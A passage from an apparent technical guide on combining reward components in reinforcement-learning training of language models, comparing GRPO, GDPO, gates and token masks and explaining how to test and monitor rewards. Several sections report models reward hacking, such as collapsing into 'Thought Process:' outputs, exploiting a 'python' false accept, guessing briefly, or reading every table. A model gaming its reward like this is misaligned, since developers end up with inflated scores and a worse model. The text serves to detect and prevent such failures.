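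*SpatialCORE* (Sultan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses a partial gate. The model draws boxes around the relevant objects in an image before answering a question about their positions. It gets the full reward for accurate boxes if its answer is right, but only 30% of that reward if the answer is wrong. Accuracy was 56.33% with the gate and 54.67% without it. The published percentages fit a test of 300 questions, so the difference is only five answers. The comparison also doesn't show whether 30% works better than a full gate.

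Averaging many separate judgments is most justified when a language model does the checking. *Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier and colleagues, 2026) has a verifier answer a list of yes-or-no questions about each response and uses the fraction answered "yes" as the reward. If the verifier's errors are independent, the variance of an average over K items is at most 1/(4K), while that of a single verdict can be as high as 1/4. However, averaging biases the reward towards incomplete responses, since meeting two of three requirements earns about 0.67 when strict grading would give 0.

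They derive a condition under which the checklist is sure to give a more accurate update than a single verdict for an incomplete response:

(f′ + aΔ)² + 1/(4K) ≤ f

Here f is how often the single verdict wrongly accepts a response, f′ is how often the checklist verifier wrongly accepts an item, a is the checklist verifier's true-acceptance rate minus f′, and Δ is the share of requirements the response meets. For their smaller verifier, f was 0.338, f′ was 0.283 and a was 0.590. With three items, the left-hand side is 0.31 for a response that meets one requirement, which satisfies the condition, and 0.54 for a response that meets two, which doesn't. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover near misses such as B, which earn the most partial credit.

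With the smaller verifier, training on the checklist scored 84.2% on an instruction-following benchmark, compared with 80.8% for training on a single verdict. With a verifier six times larger, the checklist scored 85.0% and the single verdict 85.6%. The benefit of averaging seems to shrink as the verifier improves, and components that a program can check exactly have little noise to average out. In the version where the model judges its own outputs, a complete pass gets a reward of 1 and all other scores are scaled down. This keeps near misses below complete passes, but GRPO cancels the scaling in any group without a complete pass.

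Yan and colleagues observe that a correct output can get a negative advantage under a summed reward. They prove that this must happen to at least one correct output if the correct outputs' average is below the group's mean. Their argument that this condition is also necessary fails for a group of B, C and D, where the mean sum is 3.89 and the correct outputs average 4, yet D's advantage is −1.07. In theorem proving, a negative advantage like this would discourage a valid proof for being long. For the lease record, discouraging D may be right if the citations matter, although D's advantage here is also well below B's −0.27.

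Their remedy uses correctness to set the sign of the advantage and the other rewards to set its size. It rescales each output's auxiliary total to a value S that runs from 0 to 1 within the group. A correct output gets an advantage of S, and a wrong one gets −(1 − S). Once the share of correct outputs passes a threshold, the method returns to ordinary GRPO. One flaw is that a correct output gets an advantage of zero if its auxiliary total is the lowest in the group, so the method doesn't always reinforce correct outputs.

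The prover trained this way solved 31 of 644 problems on the PutnamBench benchmark, compared with 27 for a correctness-only reward and 24 for the sum. However, its training data contained more hard problems, which may explain some of the gain.

These designs give the lease outputs the following advantages. The partial gate multiplies the other four scores by 0.3 when the answer is wrong.

| Output | Equal sum | Answer worth half | Partial gate | Full gate | Sign from the answer |
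|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1.63 | −1.39 | −1.06 | −0.78 | −1.00 |
| B | +0.56 | −0.09 | −0.46 | −0.78 | −0.08 |
| C | +1.35 | +1.44 | +1.67 | +1.65 | +1.00 |
| D | +0.16 | +0.73 | +0.58 | +0.68 | +0.50 |
| E | −0.44 | −0.68 | −0.73 | −0.78 | −0.50 |
| B, in a group with only A and E | +1.19 | +1.19 | +1.19 | 0 | 0 |

The last row matters most on hard prompts. A heavier answer weight and a partial gate both correct the order when the group contains a right answer, but when every answer in the group is wrong, they reinforce B as strongly as the plain sum does.

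### Choosing a design

None of the experiments compares all these designs on one structured-output task, so the following procedure is based on the arithmetic above and on results from other tasks.

1. Write down the one requirement that an output must meet to be useful, as a yes-or-no test that also accepts correct refusals. If there are two such requirements, combine them into one test, provided the starting model sometimes passes it.

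2. Work out the most reward that a lazy routine could earn without meeting that requirement. Good candidates are an empty record, a refusal, a citation of every passage and a copied sentence. If a routine outscores a useful but imperfect output, the plain sum is unsafe.

3. Sample groups from the starting model and count how many contain no output that passes the test. If there are few, use a full gate. It removes the farmable credit, and the successful outputs still provide a training signal.

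4. If many groups contain no success, look at what the partial credit pays for. Use a weighted sum or a partial gate if the credit is mostly for steps that the right answer requires, as in *TIER*. With a weighted sum, make the primary weight at least as large as the others combined. Neither the weight nor the gate's percentage will affect groups without a success, so the components themselves have to be hard to farm.

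5. If the partial credit is easy to farm but the model can't yet succeed without it, introduce the rewards in stages. Train on the prerequisite skill first, and switch to the full gate once most groups contain a success. The first stage should stay short and should not teach a habit that the second has to undo, as may have happened when Ground-GRPO trained only on answerable questions before rewarding refusals.

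6. Keep the plain sum only if no lazy routine scores well and one output can maximise every component. Even then, calculate the advantages for a few prepared groups by hand, including one without a right answer.

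## Turning component scores into model updates

Once developers have the component scores, they must decide whether to normalise the total or each component separately, and whether to apply each result to the whole output or only to some of its tokens.

### Normalising each component separately

GRPO adds the scores and then normalises the total. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, propose the reverse order. Their method, developed at NVIDIA, has three steps:

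1. Normalise each component within the group, using its own mean and standard deviation.
2. Multiply each result by the component's weight and add them up.
3. Normalise the sums across the whole batch of prompts, so that adding more components doesn't make the updates larger.

They illustrate the difference with two outputs and two binary rewards:

| Totals of the two outputs | GRPO advantages | GDPO advantages before step 3 |
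|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | −0.71, +0.71 | −0.71, +0.71 |
| 0 and 2 | −0.71, +0.71 | −1.41, +1.41 |

They argue that an output earning both rewards should get a stronger training signal than one earning a single reward, and that GRPO can't provide this. *BalCapRL* (2026), on training models to caption images, proves more generally that swapping one combination of scores for another with the same total never changes the advantage under GRPO, but usually does when each score is normalised separately.

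One of Liu and colleagues' examples doesn't work, though. It has three outputs that score (1, 1, 0) on one reward and (0, 0, 1) on the other, so each totals 1. They write that GDPO gives these outputs non-zero advantages. But the second list swaps the ones and zeros of the first, so each output's two normalised scores are equal in size and opposite in sign, and they sum to zero when the rewards are weighted equally.

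It helps to write both methods as weighted sums of each score's distance from its group mean:

GRPO advantage = sum of [weight × (score − mean)] / standard deviation of the total

GDPO advantage = sum of [(weight / standard deviation of that component) × (score − mean)]

GDPO is therefore a weighted sum whose weights change from group to group. For a pass-or-fail component with pass rate p, passing is worth 1/√(p(1 − p)) more than failing. This difference is 2.0 if half the outputs pass, and 4.1 if either one in sixteen or fifteen in sixteen pass. The method amplifies rare successes, which is useful for right answers to hard questions, but it amplifies rare failures just as much, even minor ones.

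GDPO has one clear advantage over GRPO: it applies the weights after normalising, so a component with a tenth of the weight still has a tenth of the effect. GRPO cancels a small auxiliary weight in groups without a right answer. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) gives another example, in which agents earned a small extra reward for predicting what they would observe next. Varying the coefficient of this reward over a tenfold range left the amplified advantages at about 7 to 9, and every run collapsed. With GDPO, the developer has to apply the weight in step 2, because step 1 cancels any weight built into the score itself.

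### GDPO on the lease outputs

Here are the normalised scores for the five lease outputs, with equal weights:

| Output | Schema | Selection | Faithfulness | Answerability | Answer | GDPO sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −2.00 | −0.79 | −1.22 | −1.22 | −0.82 | −6.06 |
| B | +0.50 | +0.79 | +0.82 | +0.82 | −0.82 | +2.11 |
| C | +0.50 | +1.58 | +0.82 | +0.82 | +1.22 | +4.94 |
| D | +0.50 | −0.79 | −1.22 | +0.82 | +1.22 | +0.53 |
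| E | +0.50 | −0.79 | +0.82 | −1.22 | −0.82 | −1.52 |

B still scores higher than D, even though B's answer is wrong. If this group were the whole batch, step 3 would turn the sums into −1.64, +0.57, +1.34, +0.14 and −0.41, almost the same as the advantages from the plain sum. Dividing by the components' standard deviations changes little here because all five are similar, between 0.40 and 0.49. For D to score higher than B, the answer would need about 1.8 times the weight of each other component, compared with about 1.7 times under the plain sum.

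The method makes more difference when one component hardly varies. Suppose that four of eight outputs have the right answer, and the developer adds a style component that fails any answer ending in a full stop. Only one output does, and its answer is right. It gets +1 for the answer but −2.65 for style, a total of −1.65. The four wrong outputs each get −1 for the answer and +0.38 for style, a total of −0.62, so they rank above the correct output with the full stop on these two components.

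A related problem affects GRPO's total. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves a lower bound on the noise in a prompt's update that grows as the variance of its rewards shrinks. One way to limit this is the minimum standard deviation that *EviOmni* used. Another is to replace scores with ranks. *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (Song, Wu and colleagues, 2026) does this when training a model to talk with simulated dementia patients. It ranks the outputs on each component, rescales the ranks to run from −1 to 1, and gives tied outputs the middle of the ranks they share. If one output in eight beats seven tied ones, it gets +1 and the others get −0.14, whereas GRPO would give +2.65 and −0.38. An even split gives ±0.57, so ranking still exaggerates the lone output's push, but by less. Ranking also discards the size of a difference, so 0.99 against 1 counts as much as 0 against 1.

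### Tool calling and the missing standard deviation

Liu and colleagues tested GDPO on tool calling, with a format reward of 0 or 1 and a correctness reward from −3 to 3. They trained two small models for 100 steps in groups of four, and repeated each run five times. On a standard tool-calling benchmark, the averages were:

| Model and training | Accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters, untrained | 17.9% | 4.7% |
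| GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| GRPO without the standard deviation | 29.3% | 0% |
| GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% |
| 3 billion parameters, untrained | 31.9% | 58.4% |
| GRPO | 39.2% | 81.6% |
| GDPO | 40.9% | 82.2% |

The gains over GRPO are modest, but the five repeats make them more credible than most in this field.

When the mean was subtracted without dividing by the standard deviation, the model failed to learn the format in all five runs. This is more surprising, because subtracting the mean alone does separate totals of (0, 1) from (0, 2). Liu and colleagues attribute the failure to instability. A likelier cause is that GRPO's division had been amplifying the format reward in groups that differed only in format, as it did the 0.1 for a runnable SQL query. Without the division, the format reward keeps its original size. The amplification that makes a trivial component dangerous may therefore also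 be what lets the model learn a small but necessary one. Accuracy hardly fell, so the benchmark evidently doesn't require the format.

### Conditioning an easy reward on a hard one

Liu and colleagues also trained models on mathematics problems, with one reward for the right answer and one for staying under 4,000 tokens. The length reward was much easier to earn. Under both GRPO and GDPO, a 1.5-billion-parameter model earned nearly all of it within about 100 steps, and its correctness fell at first. Correctness then recovered better under GDPO, while under GRPO it began to fall again after about 400 steps.

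They then tried to make a 7-billion-parameter model care more about correctness by lowering the length weight. Reducing it from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong responses on AIME, a set of competition problems, by at most 1.3 points. Only a weight of 0.25 had a clear effect. What worked better was to pay the length reward only when the answer was right, which is a gate on that one component:

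| Training of the 7-billion-parameter model | AIME accuracy | Responses over 4,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| GRPO, separate length reward | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| GDPO, separate length reward | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| GRPO, length reward only if correct | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| GDPO, length reward only if correct | 57.7% | 12.3% |

Only the last run beat the untrained model's accuracy. The first GDPO run lost accuracy, though less than GRPO did. With the condition in place, lowering the length weight also steadily raised the share of overlong responses, as expected. It therefore makes sense for developers to decide on the condition before tuning the weights.

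### What other researchers found

Li and colleagues also tested combined rewards with separate normalisation, using MO-GRPO, an earlier method that normalises each component and adds the results, as GDPO does before step 3. It failed in almost the same way as the plain sum. On Qwen3-4B with the brevity reward, pass@4 was 0.217, compared with 0.220 for the sum, and the model again wrote nine-token guesses. With the reward for negative answers, pass@4 was 0.021 and every answer was negative.

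GDPO's extra step would probably not have helped. The normalised scores in each group already add up to zero, so step 3 only divides the whole batch by one number, and the model still gains as much from an easy success as from a hard one. Liu and colleagues' length limit was also twenty times as high as Li and colleagues', so more answers could be both right and short enough.

Ban, Xie and colleagues (2026) got mixed results in *Arena-T2I Hard*, where they trained an image generator on two rewards, one for looks and one for faithfulness to the prompt, measured as the share of "yes" answers to a checklist. On 1,000 prompts, a judge model preferred the GDPO images to those from a plain weighted sum 51.3% to 48.7%, a difference too small to mean much. On faithfulness alone, the weighted sum won 57.2% to 42.8%, although the program that extracted these verdicts from the judge's comments couldn't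 read 30% to 40% of them. Normalisation gives both rewards similar influence, so it probably strengthened the one for looks at the expense of the checklist.

Ban and colleagues also tried normalising each checklist question separately. This version lost to both of the others, with win rates of 47.2% against GDPO and 46.1% against the weighted sum. It gave more weight to prompts with more questions, and a question that only one image in the group failed produced a large advantage, as in the stray full stop example. This is a reason to normalise a checklist as one component, even when the developer logs each item.

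*CorrGRPO* compared the methods on programming tasks with seven reward components. Averaged over four benchmarks, GDPO was within 0.2 points of GRPO at three model sizes and 1.6 points ahead at the largest, 7 billion parameters. The paper's own method beat GRPO at every size, by 0.8 to 4.2 points, even though it ranks the outputs within each group the same way GRPO does. It keeps the total reward but divides by a number that depends only on how the components correlate. If the outputs in a group differ only by a format reward of 0.05, their advantages stay small too, so groups whose outputs differ in something important count for more. This suggests that how much each group counts may matter as much as the ranking within it.

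*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioners' log, lists four attempts at separate normalisation, none of which beat a baseline with a single gated reward. The log attributes two of the failures to dilution of the correctness signal, but one of the other attempts ran out of memory and the other was unstable, so the four were not a clean test of the method. Like Li and colleagues, the log recommends making auxiliary rewards conditional on correctness before considering their scale.

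### Giving each score to the tokens it concerns

Normalisation can't solve the other problem with D, whose single advantage applies to both the correct "60" and the irrelevant "P1". A mask can, because it limits a component's advantage to chosen tokens. The clearest test of this is *TRUST-SQL*, in which a model answers questions about a database without seeing its list of tables and columns in advance. The model works in four phases:

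1. In Explore, it queries the database to find out which tables and columns exist.
2. In Propose, it commits to a list of the ones it needs.
3. In Generate, it writes a SQL query and sees the result.
4. In Confirm, it submits the final query.

The Propose step helped before any reinforcement learning. In a pilot with an 8-billion-parameter model, invented tables and columns caused 26.4% of failures when the model only explored and confirmed, 14.2% when it also tested its query, and 2.8% with the Propose step. Many of the failures then shifted to other causes. After supervised training alone, a smaller model scored 46.2% with the step and 45.1% without it.

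Training uses two rewards. The reward for the whole output is 1 for the right query result, 0.2 for a query that runs but returns the wrong result, and 0 for one that fails, plus 0.1 for following the protocol. The other reward is for the schema, which here means the database's structure, not the format of the model's output. It is 1 if the proposed tables and columns exactly match those in the reference query and the final result is right, and 0 otherwise. The trainer normalises the two rewards separately. It applies the first to every token and the second, with a weight of 0.25, only to tokens up to the last proposal.

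A group of four shows the effect, assuming that every output follows the protocol and the two losses average over tokens in the same way:

| Proposal | Query result | Whole-output reward | Schema reward | Advantage up to the proposal | Advantage after it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| exact | right | 1.1 | 1 | +1.43 | +1.00 |
| one extra column | right | 1.1 | 0 | +0.86 | +1.00 |
| exact | wrong | 0.3 | 0 | −1.14 | −1.00 |
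| wrong tables | wrong | 0.3 | 0 | −1.14 | −1.00 |

The schema reward can't affect the query, but the query's result still affects the exploration. It should, since a query can fail because of what the model did or didn't find. The third row is harder to defend. An exact proposal followed by a wrong query gets the same advantages as a wrong proposal, even though the paper describes the schema reward as a signal about exploration that holds regardless of errors in the query. The reward adds only a preference for exact proposals among the outputs that succeed.

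The paper compared several versions on the development questions of the BIRD benchmark:

| Reward | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Query result and protocol only | 60.9% |
| Schema reward added to the total, one advantage | 58.7% |
| Separate tracks, schema weight 0.125 | 64.0% |
| Separate tracks, schema weight 0.25 | 64.5% |
| Separate tracks, schema weight 0.375 | 54.2% |
| Separate tracks, schema reward paid even if the result is wrong | 52.7% |
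| Separate tracks, partial credit for extra columns | 64.0% |

Mixing the schema reward into the total was worse than leaving it out, while masking it scored 3.6 points higher than leaving it out. The paper's headline figure, a 9.9% relative improvement over standard GRPO, compares the masked run's 64.5% with the mixed run. The relative gain over the run without a schema reward is 5.9%. The partial-credit version gives no reward unless the proposal includes every needed table and column and the result is correct. It then gives a higher reward the fewer extra tables and columns the proposal has. Its half-point deficit means little, since only the sampling at test time was repeated, not the training.

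When the schema reward didn't depend on the query's result, the model took more turns (6.71 on average, compared with 5.64) and was 8 points less accurate than with no schema reward. With the weight at 0.375, it also kept exploring at the expense of writing the query. A developer who adds masks still needs the gate, because a mask controls which tokens receive credit but doesn't stop the model from earning that credit without doing the task.

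Even the default reward had a loophole. A 4-billion-parameter model trained without the supervised first stage learned to request every table and column in its first turn and finish in about four actions. It scored 59.9%, compared with 64.9% for the full method and 46.2% for supervised training alone. The schema reward checks only what the model proposes, so the model loses no reward by looking at everything first. This didn't ruin performance on BIRD, but it doesn't work on a database too large to read in one turn.

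### A separate reward for each edit

Gao and Marttinen go further in *MAVEN*, which rewards each addition, removal or link in the evidence list. Each of these rewards applies only to the tokens of that action, and the trainer normalises it against rewards for the same type of action in the group. If a model adds a misleading passage and later removes it, the update can discourage the addition and encourage the removal. The reward weights are 0.5 for adding, 0.3 for linking, 0.2 for removing and 1 for the answer.

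Unlike in *TRUST-SQL*, the answer's own reward never reaches the evidence tokens. The link between them is the verifier's value for the evidence, which measures how much easier it makes the gold answer to predict. This creates a difficulty when passages are useful only together. Suppose one clause says "the notice period is the one in Schedule 2" and Schedule 2 says "60 days for notices". Each has a value of about 0 alone, and together they have 0.9. Whichever the model adds first would earn nothing. Gao and Marttinen therefore combine the immediate gain with hindsight credit, which is how much the final list's value would fall without the passage:

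reward for adding = 0.6 × immediate gain + 0.4 × hindsight credit

The reward is now 0.36 for the first passage and 0.9 for the second, ignoring a cap on the immediate gain. The rule works less well for the original lease, where P2 alone had a value of −0.5 and P5 is enough without it. Adding P2 first gives a reward of −0.3, even though P2 belongs to the gold set. The link reward, which is given when two passages are worth more together than separately, offsets this slightly. It applies to P2 and P5 because P2 is misleading without P5.

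Removing one reward at a time showed that the actions depend on one another. Without the reward for dropping, the model kept more irrelevant passages, as expected, but its final list also covered less of the gold evidence. Removing the reward for adding also made it keep more irrelevant passages. A mask limits where an advantage applies, but all the tokens share the same model weights, and a better decision at one step changes what the later steps have to do. Gao and Marttinen didn't test the same rewards without masks, so we can't tell how much the masks contributed to their gains.

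### When fields depend on one another

For the lease record, the obvious mask gives each field only its own component's advantage. An alternative follows *TRUST-SQL* and applies each component to every token up to the end of the field it scores, because earlier tokens can influence that field and later ones can't. In the second design, the schema, faithfulness and answer scores cover the whole record, since they depend on its last field. With the normalised scores from the table of five outputs, the advantages are:

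| Tokens | No mask | Own field only | Everything up to the field |
|---|---|---|---|
| B, "P2" | +2.11 | +0.79 | +1.29 |
| B, "30 days" | +2.11 | −0.82 | +0.50 |
| D, "P1, P4" | +0.53 | −0.79 | −0.29 |
| D, "60 days" | +0.53 | +1.22 | +0.50 |

Both masks separate D's good field from its bad one. On B, the first mask discourages the wrong answer, "30 days", but rewards the mistake that led to it, which was stopping before P5. B has cited only P2 by the time it writes its answer, and "30 days" matches P2. Training on this signal would make the model more likely to cite P2 alone and less likely to report what P2 contains. Similarly, the strong advantage for D's "60 days" encourages an answer that doesn't follow from the passages cited just before it. The second mask keeps some link between the fields, but it still reinforces B's wrong answer, so it needs a gate or a heavier answer weight.

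Other parts of the record are even harder to separate. Faithfulness is a relation between the evidence and the answer, so a failure can't be attributed to either field alone. In E, once the model has written "false" for the answerable flag, the format requires everything after it to be empty, so penalizing the empty answer could only push the model towards an invalid record. If the model reasons before writing the record, it probably makes all these decisions in its reasoning, which masks confined to the fields would miss. A's JSON is broken and its fields can't be parsed, so the trainer has to either find the field boundaries in the broken text or apply A's penalty to the whole output.

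Masks make the most sense where a program can judge an earlier part without knowing the later one, as with a list of tables. Where fields depend on each other more closely, building the dependence into the scores is safer. Ban and colleagues did this in their checklist, where a question such as "Is the cat red?" automatically fails if the image contains no cat. A model trained without that rule won only 45.8% of comparisons with the full version. The lease scores could likewise give no selection credit until the list includes both P2 and P5, as *TRUST-SQL*'s partial-credit version does with needed columns. B's "P2" would then get −0.5 from its own field instead of +0.79.

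## Testing the reward and watching it during training

Once training has started, a mistake in the reward is hard to distinguish from a model's inability to learn. In *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Verma (2026) therefore advises developers to test the reward on handwritten good, bad and near-miss outputs before training on it.

### Ranking prepared outputs

The developer writes outputs with known faults, ranks them as a user would, and checks whether the total reward gives the same order. The lease example already includes a lucky guess (D) and a confident refusal (E). The test also needs an empty output, one that cites everything, and a correct answer in different words. This table scores them with the equal sum and with the full gate on the answer, using exact match for the answer and an entailment model for faithfulness:

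| Output | A person's rank | Equal sum | Full gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| C: "60 days", citing P2 and P5 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| "Sixty days", citing P2 and P5 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| "60 days", citing all six | 3 | 4.5 | 0.9 |
| D: "60 days", citing P1 and P4 | 4 | 3 | 0.6 |
| E: declines | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| B: "30 days", citing P2 | 6 | 3.67 | 0 |
| An empty object, {} | 7 | 0 | 0 |

E ranks above B because a tenant who gets no answer will look further, while one who believes "30 days" will give notice late.

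As before, the sum ranks B above D, and the gate corrects this. The answer check also wrongly marks down the paraphrase, because "sixty days" doesn't match "60 days". The paraphrase therefore loses one point in five under the sum, which ranks it below citing everything, and loses the whole reward under the gate. Changing the weights can't fix this, so the check has to treat the two forms as equal. The developer should then repeat the test with P2 and P5 removed from the file, and declining should rank first.

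Outputs that the total reward ranks correctly may not stay in that order after normalisation. *Function-Structured Reinforcement Learning with Executable Verifiers for Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) proves an ordering for its total reward but warns that this does not guarantee anything about token advantages after normalisation. If the trainer normalises components separately or masks tokens, the developer should also calculate the advantages for the prepared group.

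The prepared outputs should also go through the whole training program, because faults can occur outside the scoring function. In *Hy-Memory-30B-A3B*, Fei, Kang and colleagues (2026) describe several faults that looked like healthy training. In one, the program treated malformed output as a system error, which removed the model's mistakes from training. Output A's missing brace could be lost the same way. Fei, Kang and colleagues now give every bad output a low reward and leave a question out of the average only if the answering model or judge fails to respond.

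### Testing the data behind the reward

Fei and colleagues, at Tencent, also tested the questions and grading rules from which they calculated the reward. Their model reads conversations in chunks of about ten turns and decides what a chatbot should remember. To score it, a frozen model answers questions from the stored notes, and a judge grades the answers. They applied four tests to the questions:

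- Schema validity removes items with missing fields or invalid weights and evidence identifiers.
- Causal locality requires a question about one chunk to concern that chunk. A question across chunks must have evidence from several of them when its type requires it.
- Independence of credit points ensures that earning one point doesn't automatically earn another.
- Discriminability requires the judge to order five prepared answers correctly. The reference answer and a paraphrase should get full credit, a partial answer partial credit, and a plausible wrong answer and a refusal none.

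The structural checks kept about 410,000 of 478,000 single-chunk questions and 61,000 of 72,000 cross-chunk ones, discarding about 14% and 15% respectively. To limit the amount of judging, Fei and colleagues then kept at most three ordinary questions and one "trap" per chunk, which left 164,576 ordinary questions and 8,599 traps. This cap removed more than three times as many single-chunk questions as the structural checks did. The counts don't show how many items failed the judge test. In a pilot, correct paraphrases scored 0.90 on average, losing a tenth of the credit.

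A trap asks about something the model should not have stored, such as the chatbot's generic encouragement. It plays the same role as the lease output that cites all six passages. No more than 15% of the 57,616 chunks have a trap, and none has more than one. In chunks without a trap, only a small penalty for memory growth discourages the model from storing everything.

Fei and colleagues list the audits that are still missing:

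- a human review of random items, with a measure of agreement between reviewers
- a search for near-duplicates and shared conversations between the training and test data
- calibration on strong and weak memory writers, for each type of failure
- a test of whether the judge's scores change with its prompt, its model or repeated sampling

The human review seems the most urgent because the five answers were synthetic, and a judge that ranks them correctly may still misgrade what the model writes in training.

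### Measuring each check's errors

To estimate error rates, the developer samples a few hundred outputs from the untrained model, has a person label them, and counts false accepts and false rejects separately. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of such errors. Rule-based checks of mathematical answers rarely accept a wrong answer but reject an average of 7% to 14% of right ones. One language-model judge accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of right ones. Error rates also depend on the checker's settings. Four configurations of common mathematics checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same set of rewritten but still correct answers.

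If the errors are random, they weaken the training signal by a simple factor:

signal = 1 − false-accept rate − false-reject rate

For that judge, the factor is about 0.5. The formula is exact for GRPO without division by the standard deviation. Models can often tolerate random errors. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, a model trained with flipped rewards for 40% of the questions reached 72.0% accuracy, compared with 75.9% without flips.

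Errors that the model can trigger, like the habit of vague answers described earlier, do far more harm. In a controlled arithmetic task, accuracy was 0.6% with a check that wrongly accepted outputs containing "python", compared with 85.6% with a clean check. The model didn't exploit another trigger that worked only half the time. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) treats reward hacking as a special case of false accepts. The developer should therefore try to fool each check with blank outputs, lone punctuation marks and stock openings. Gupta and Joshi describe a run in which 94% of outputs became "Thought Process:" because the judge accepted it. In another experiment, five of ten runs collapsed, mostly into empty outputs.

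The untrained model's outputs can also show which prompts have unreliable checks. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) sampled 16 programs per task and ran each against the benchmark's usual tests, about three per task, and a stricter set of about 105. The share of passing programs that failed the stricter tests predicted where false accepts would occur during training, with a rank correlation of 0.80. For the lease record, the developer could run an entailment model and a slower checklist judge on 16 outputs per question. A person has to read the cases where they disagree, because the stricter check makes mistakes too. Zhang audited every program that passed the usual tests but failed the stricter ones during training, and confirmed only 48% as wrong.

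The audit needs repeating on outputs from later in training. One verifier that Gupta and Joshi cite rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% from a stronger one.

### Finding components that overlap or conflict

The same sample shows how the components correlate. The developer should subtract each prompt's average score before calculating correlations, or easy prompts can make every component seem to rise and fall together.

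A strong positive correlation between two components suggests that they reward nearly the same thing, so that thing gets extra weight in the total. It then makes sense to drop the component that is easier to game. *Ockhamareto* (2026), which trains a model to write software tests, gives no weight to code coverage, which is how much of the code the tests run. Coverage correlates closely with how many deliberately broken programs the tests catch, but a model can raise coverage with tests that check almost nothing.

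A negative correlation between two components may mean a real conflict or a scoring mistake. Among the five lease outputs, the correlation between faithfulness and the right answer is −0.17 if E gets a default faithfulness point and +0.17 if it doesn't. Five outputs are too few to draw conclusions about a model, but they show that a default score can make compatible components appear to conflict. Correlations measured before training describe only what the model already writes, so they can change as it finds new ways to earn reward. Training briefly on each component alone, the method used to choose an anchor, also shows how far each one changes the model.

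### What to plot

During training, the developer should plot each reward component separately, along with final-answer accuracy on held-out questions and at least one measure that isn't in the reward. For the lease record, that measure could be the number of passages cited, the refusal rate on answerable questions, or a person's grades for 50 recent outputs.

The held-out set has to be large enough to detect the changes that matter. At around 50% accuracy, the 95% margin of error is about 16 points with 36 questions and 4.4 points with 500. One of Verma's models scored 66.7% on about 36 questions from a trivia benchmark and 55.6% on 500.

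*A Graph-Based Reinforcement Learning Framework for Structured Drift Diagnosis and Recovery* shows why the reward's components should be plotted separately. Its reward adds nine scores for a JSON record that diagnoses how another AI agent strayed from its task. Training raised a 2-billion-parameter model's average total from 3.68 to 5.15. The score for correct field names rose from 0.67 to 0.98 and a judge's score for content from 0.71 to 0.90, but the score for keeping the output short fell from 0.14 to 0.08. The researchers read the outputs and found longer reasoning, which the judge rewarded. When they tested the model on its real job, it rescued 27.5% of tasks after training and none before. The extra length therefore seems acceptable, though the total alone couldn't have shown this trade-off.

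### A run in which the reward rose and accuracy fell

Verma trained a 4-billion-parameter model to answer questions by searching a collection of text. The reward added the answer's word-level F1 to a score for using retrieved text, and subtracted penalties for repeated searches, malformed tool calls and the number of searches. Each part counted whether or not the answer was right.

At step 500, the model got about 26.8% of held-out answers exactly right. By step 1,000 this had fallen to 19.9%, even though the training score had risen to about 0.50 and measured grounding in retrieved text was about 88%. The model was making only about one search per question. At step 1,302, its outputs grew until they hit the length limit, and the run collapsed. Verma doubled the limit, but the run collapsed again at step 1,416.

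The reward did not reveal the problem, which Verma noticed only from the separate measurements of held-out accuracy. Verma now recommends logging every reward component, search and retrieved passage for each output, so that people can see which part of the reward the model is exploiting.

The new reward put the other terms behind a correctness gate:

reward = F1 + F1 × σ(F1) × (grounding − penalties)

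Here σ(x) is 1/(1 + e^−x), so the multiplier on the other terms is 0 when F1 is 0, 0.31 when F1 is 0.5 and 0.73 when F1 is 1. The gate also removes the penalties when the answer is wrong, so a wrong answer after ten repeated searches is penalized no more than a wrong answer after one search. For multi-step tasks, Verma later recommends keeping penalties for invalid and repeated actions outside the gate.

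Verma reports that the hacking stopped. In a later comparison, though, a run without the gate performed worse but didn't collapse, and Verma concludes that the gate improves learning but isn't necessary to prevent collapse. Other changes, such as those that kept the model exploring, may have prevented it. This is one practitioner's account, and some of its measurements are uncertain. Two evaluations of the same later model, each with 500 questions per dataset, gave averages of 30.8% and 23.1%. Verma hasn't explained the difference, which is about as large as the fall in accuracy that exposed the hacking. The account supports measuring held-out accuracy more strongly than it supports using this particular gate.

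### Reading the curves

The same curve can have a harmless cause or a serious one, so the developer should look at the outputs before changing the reward.

| Pattern | Possible causes | What to check and try |
|---|---|---|
| One component stays near its maximum | The model has learned it, or the check is too easy | Read passing outputs. If they are sound, remove the reward but keep logging the score. If the answers score zero, test the answer parser, then gate the component. |
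| One component rises as another falls | The two conflict, or the model is exploiting the rising one | If held-out accuracy is steady, adjust the weights or accept the trade. If it is falling, stop the run and gate the rising component. |
| Outputs get shorter | The model has dropped padding, or it is guessing | Check accuracy on questions that need several passages. If it is falling, reward brevity only when the answer is right. |
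| Refusals climb | The model recognises unanswerable questions better, or it is avoiding hard ones | Plot refusals on answerable questions separately. If they are climbing, reduce the reward for declining or the share of unanswerable questions. |
| The total rises but held-out accuracy doesn't | The check has false accepts, or the gain is in something accuracy doesn't measure | See which component is rising, and have a person label recent outputs that scored well on it. |
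| The total is flat | Most groups have identical rewards, or progress is slow to show | Count the identical groups. If there are many, change the prompts or the partial credit. If there are few, wait. |

A gap between reward and accuracy doesn't always mean the model is getting worse. Zhang trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model twice on the same programming tasks, once with the usual tests and once with the stricter ones. Training reward was 8.37 points higher with the usual tests, but the two trained models differed by only 0.20 points on held-out tasks. The untrained model had already made the same errors, and false accepts didn't become more common over 400 steps. A longer run or a larger model might behave differently.

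Reacting too soon can also ruin a comparison. In Verma's runs, the reward lagged behind real changes in ability by about 50 to 100 steps, so a reward that stayed flat for ten steps meant little. The lag will differ in other setups, but it helps to decide before training what result would justify stopping a run.

### Running a fair ablation

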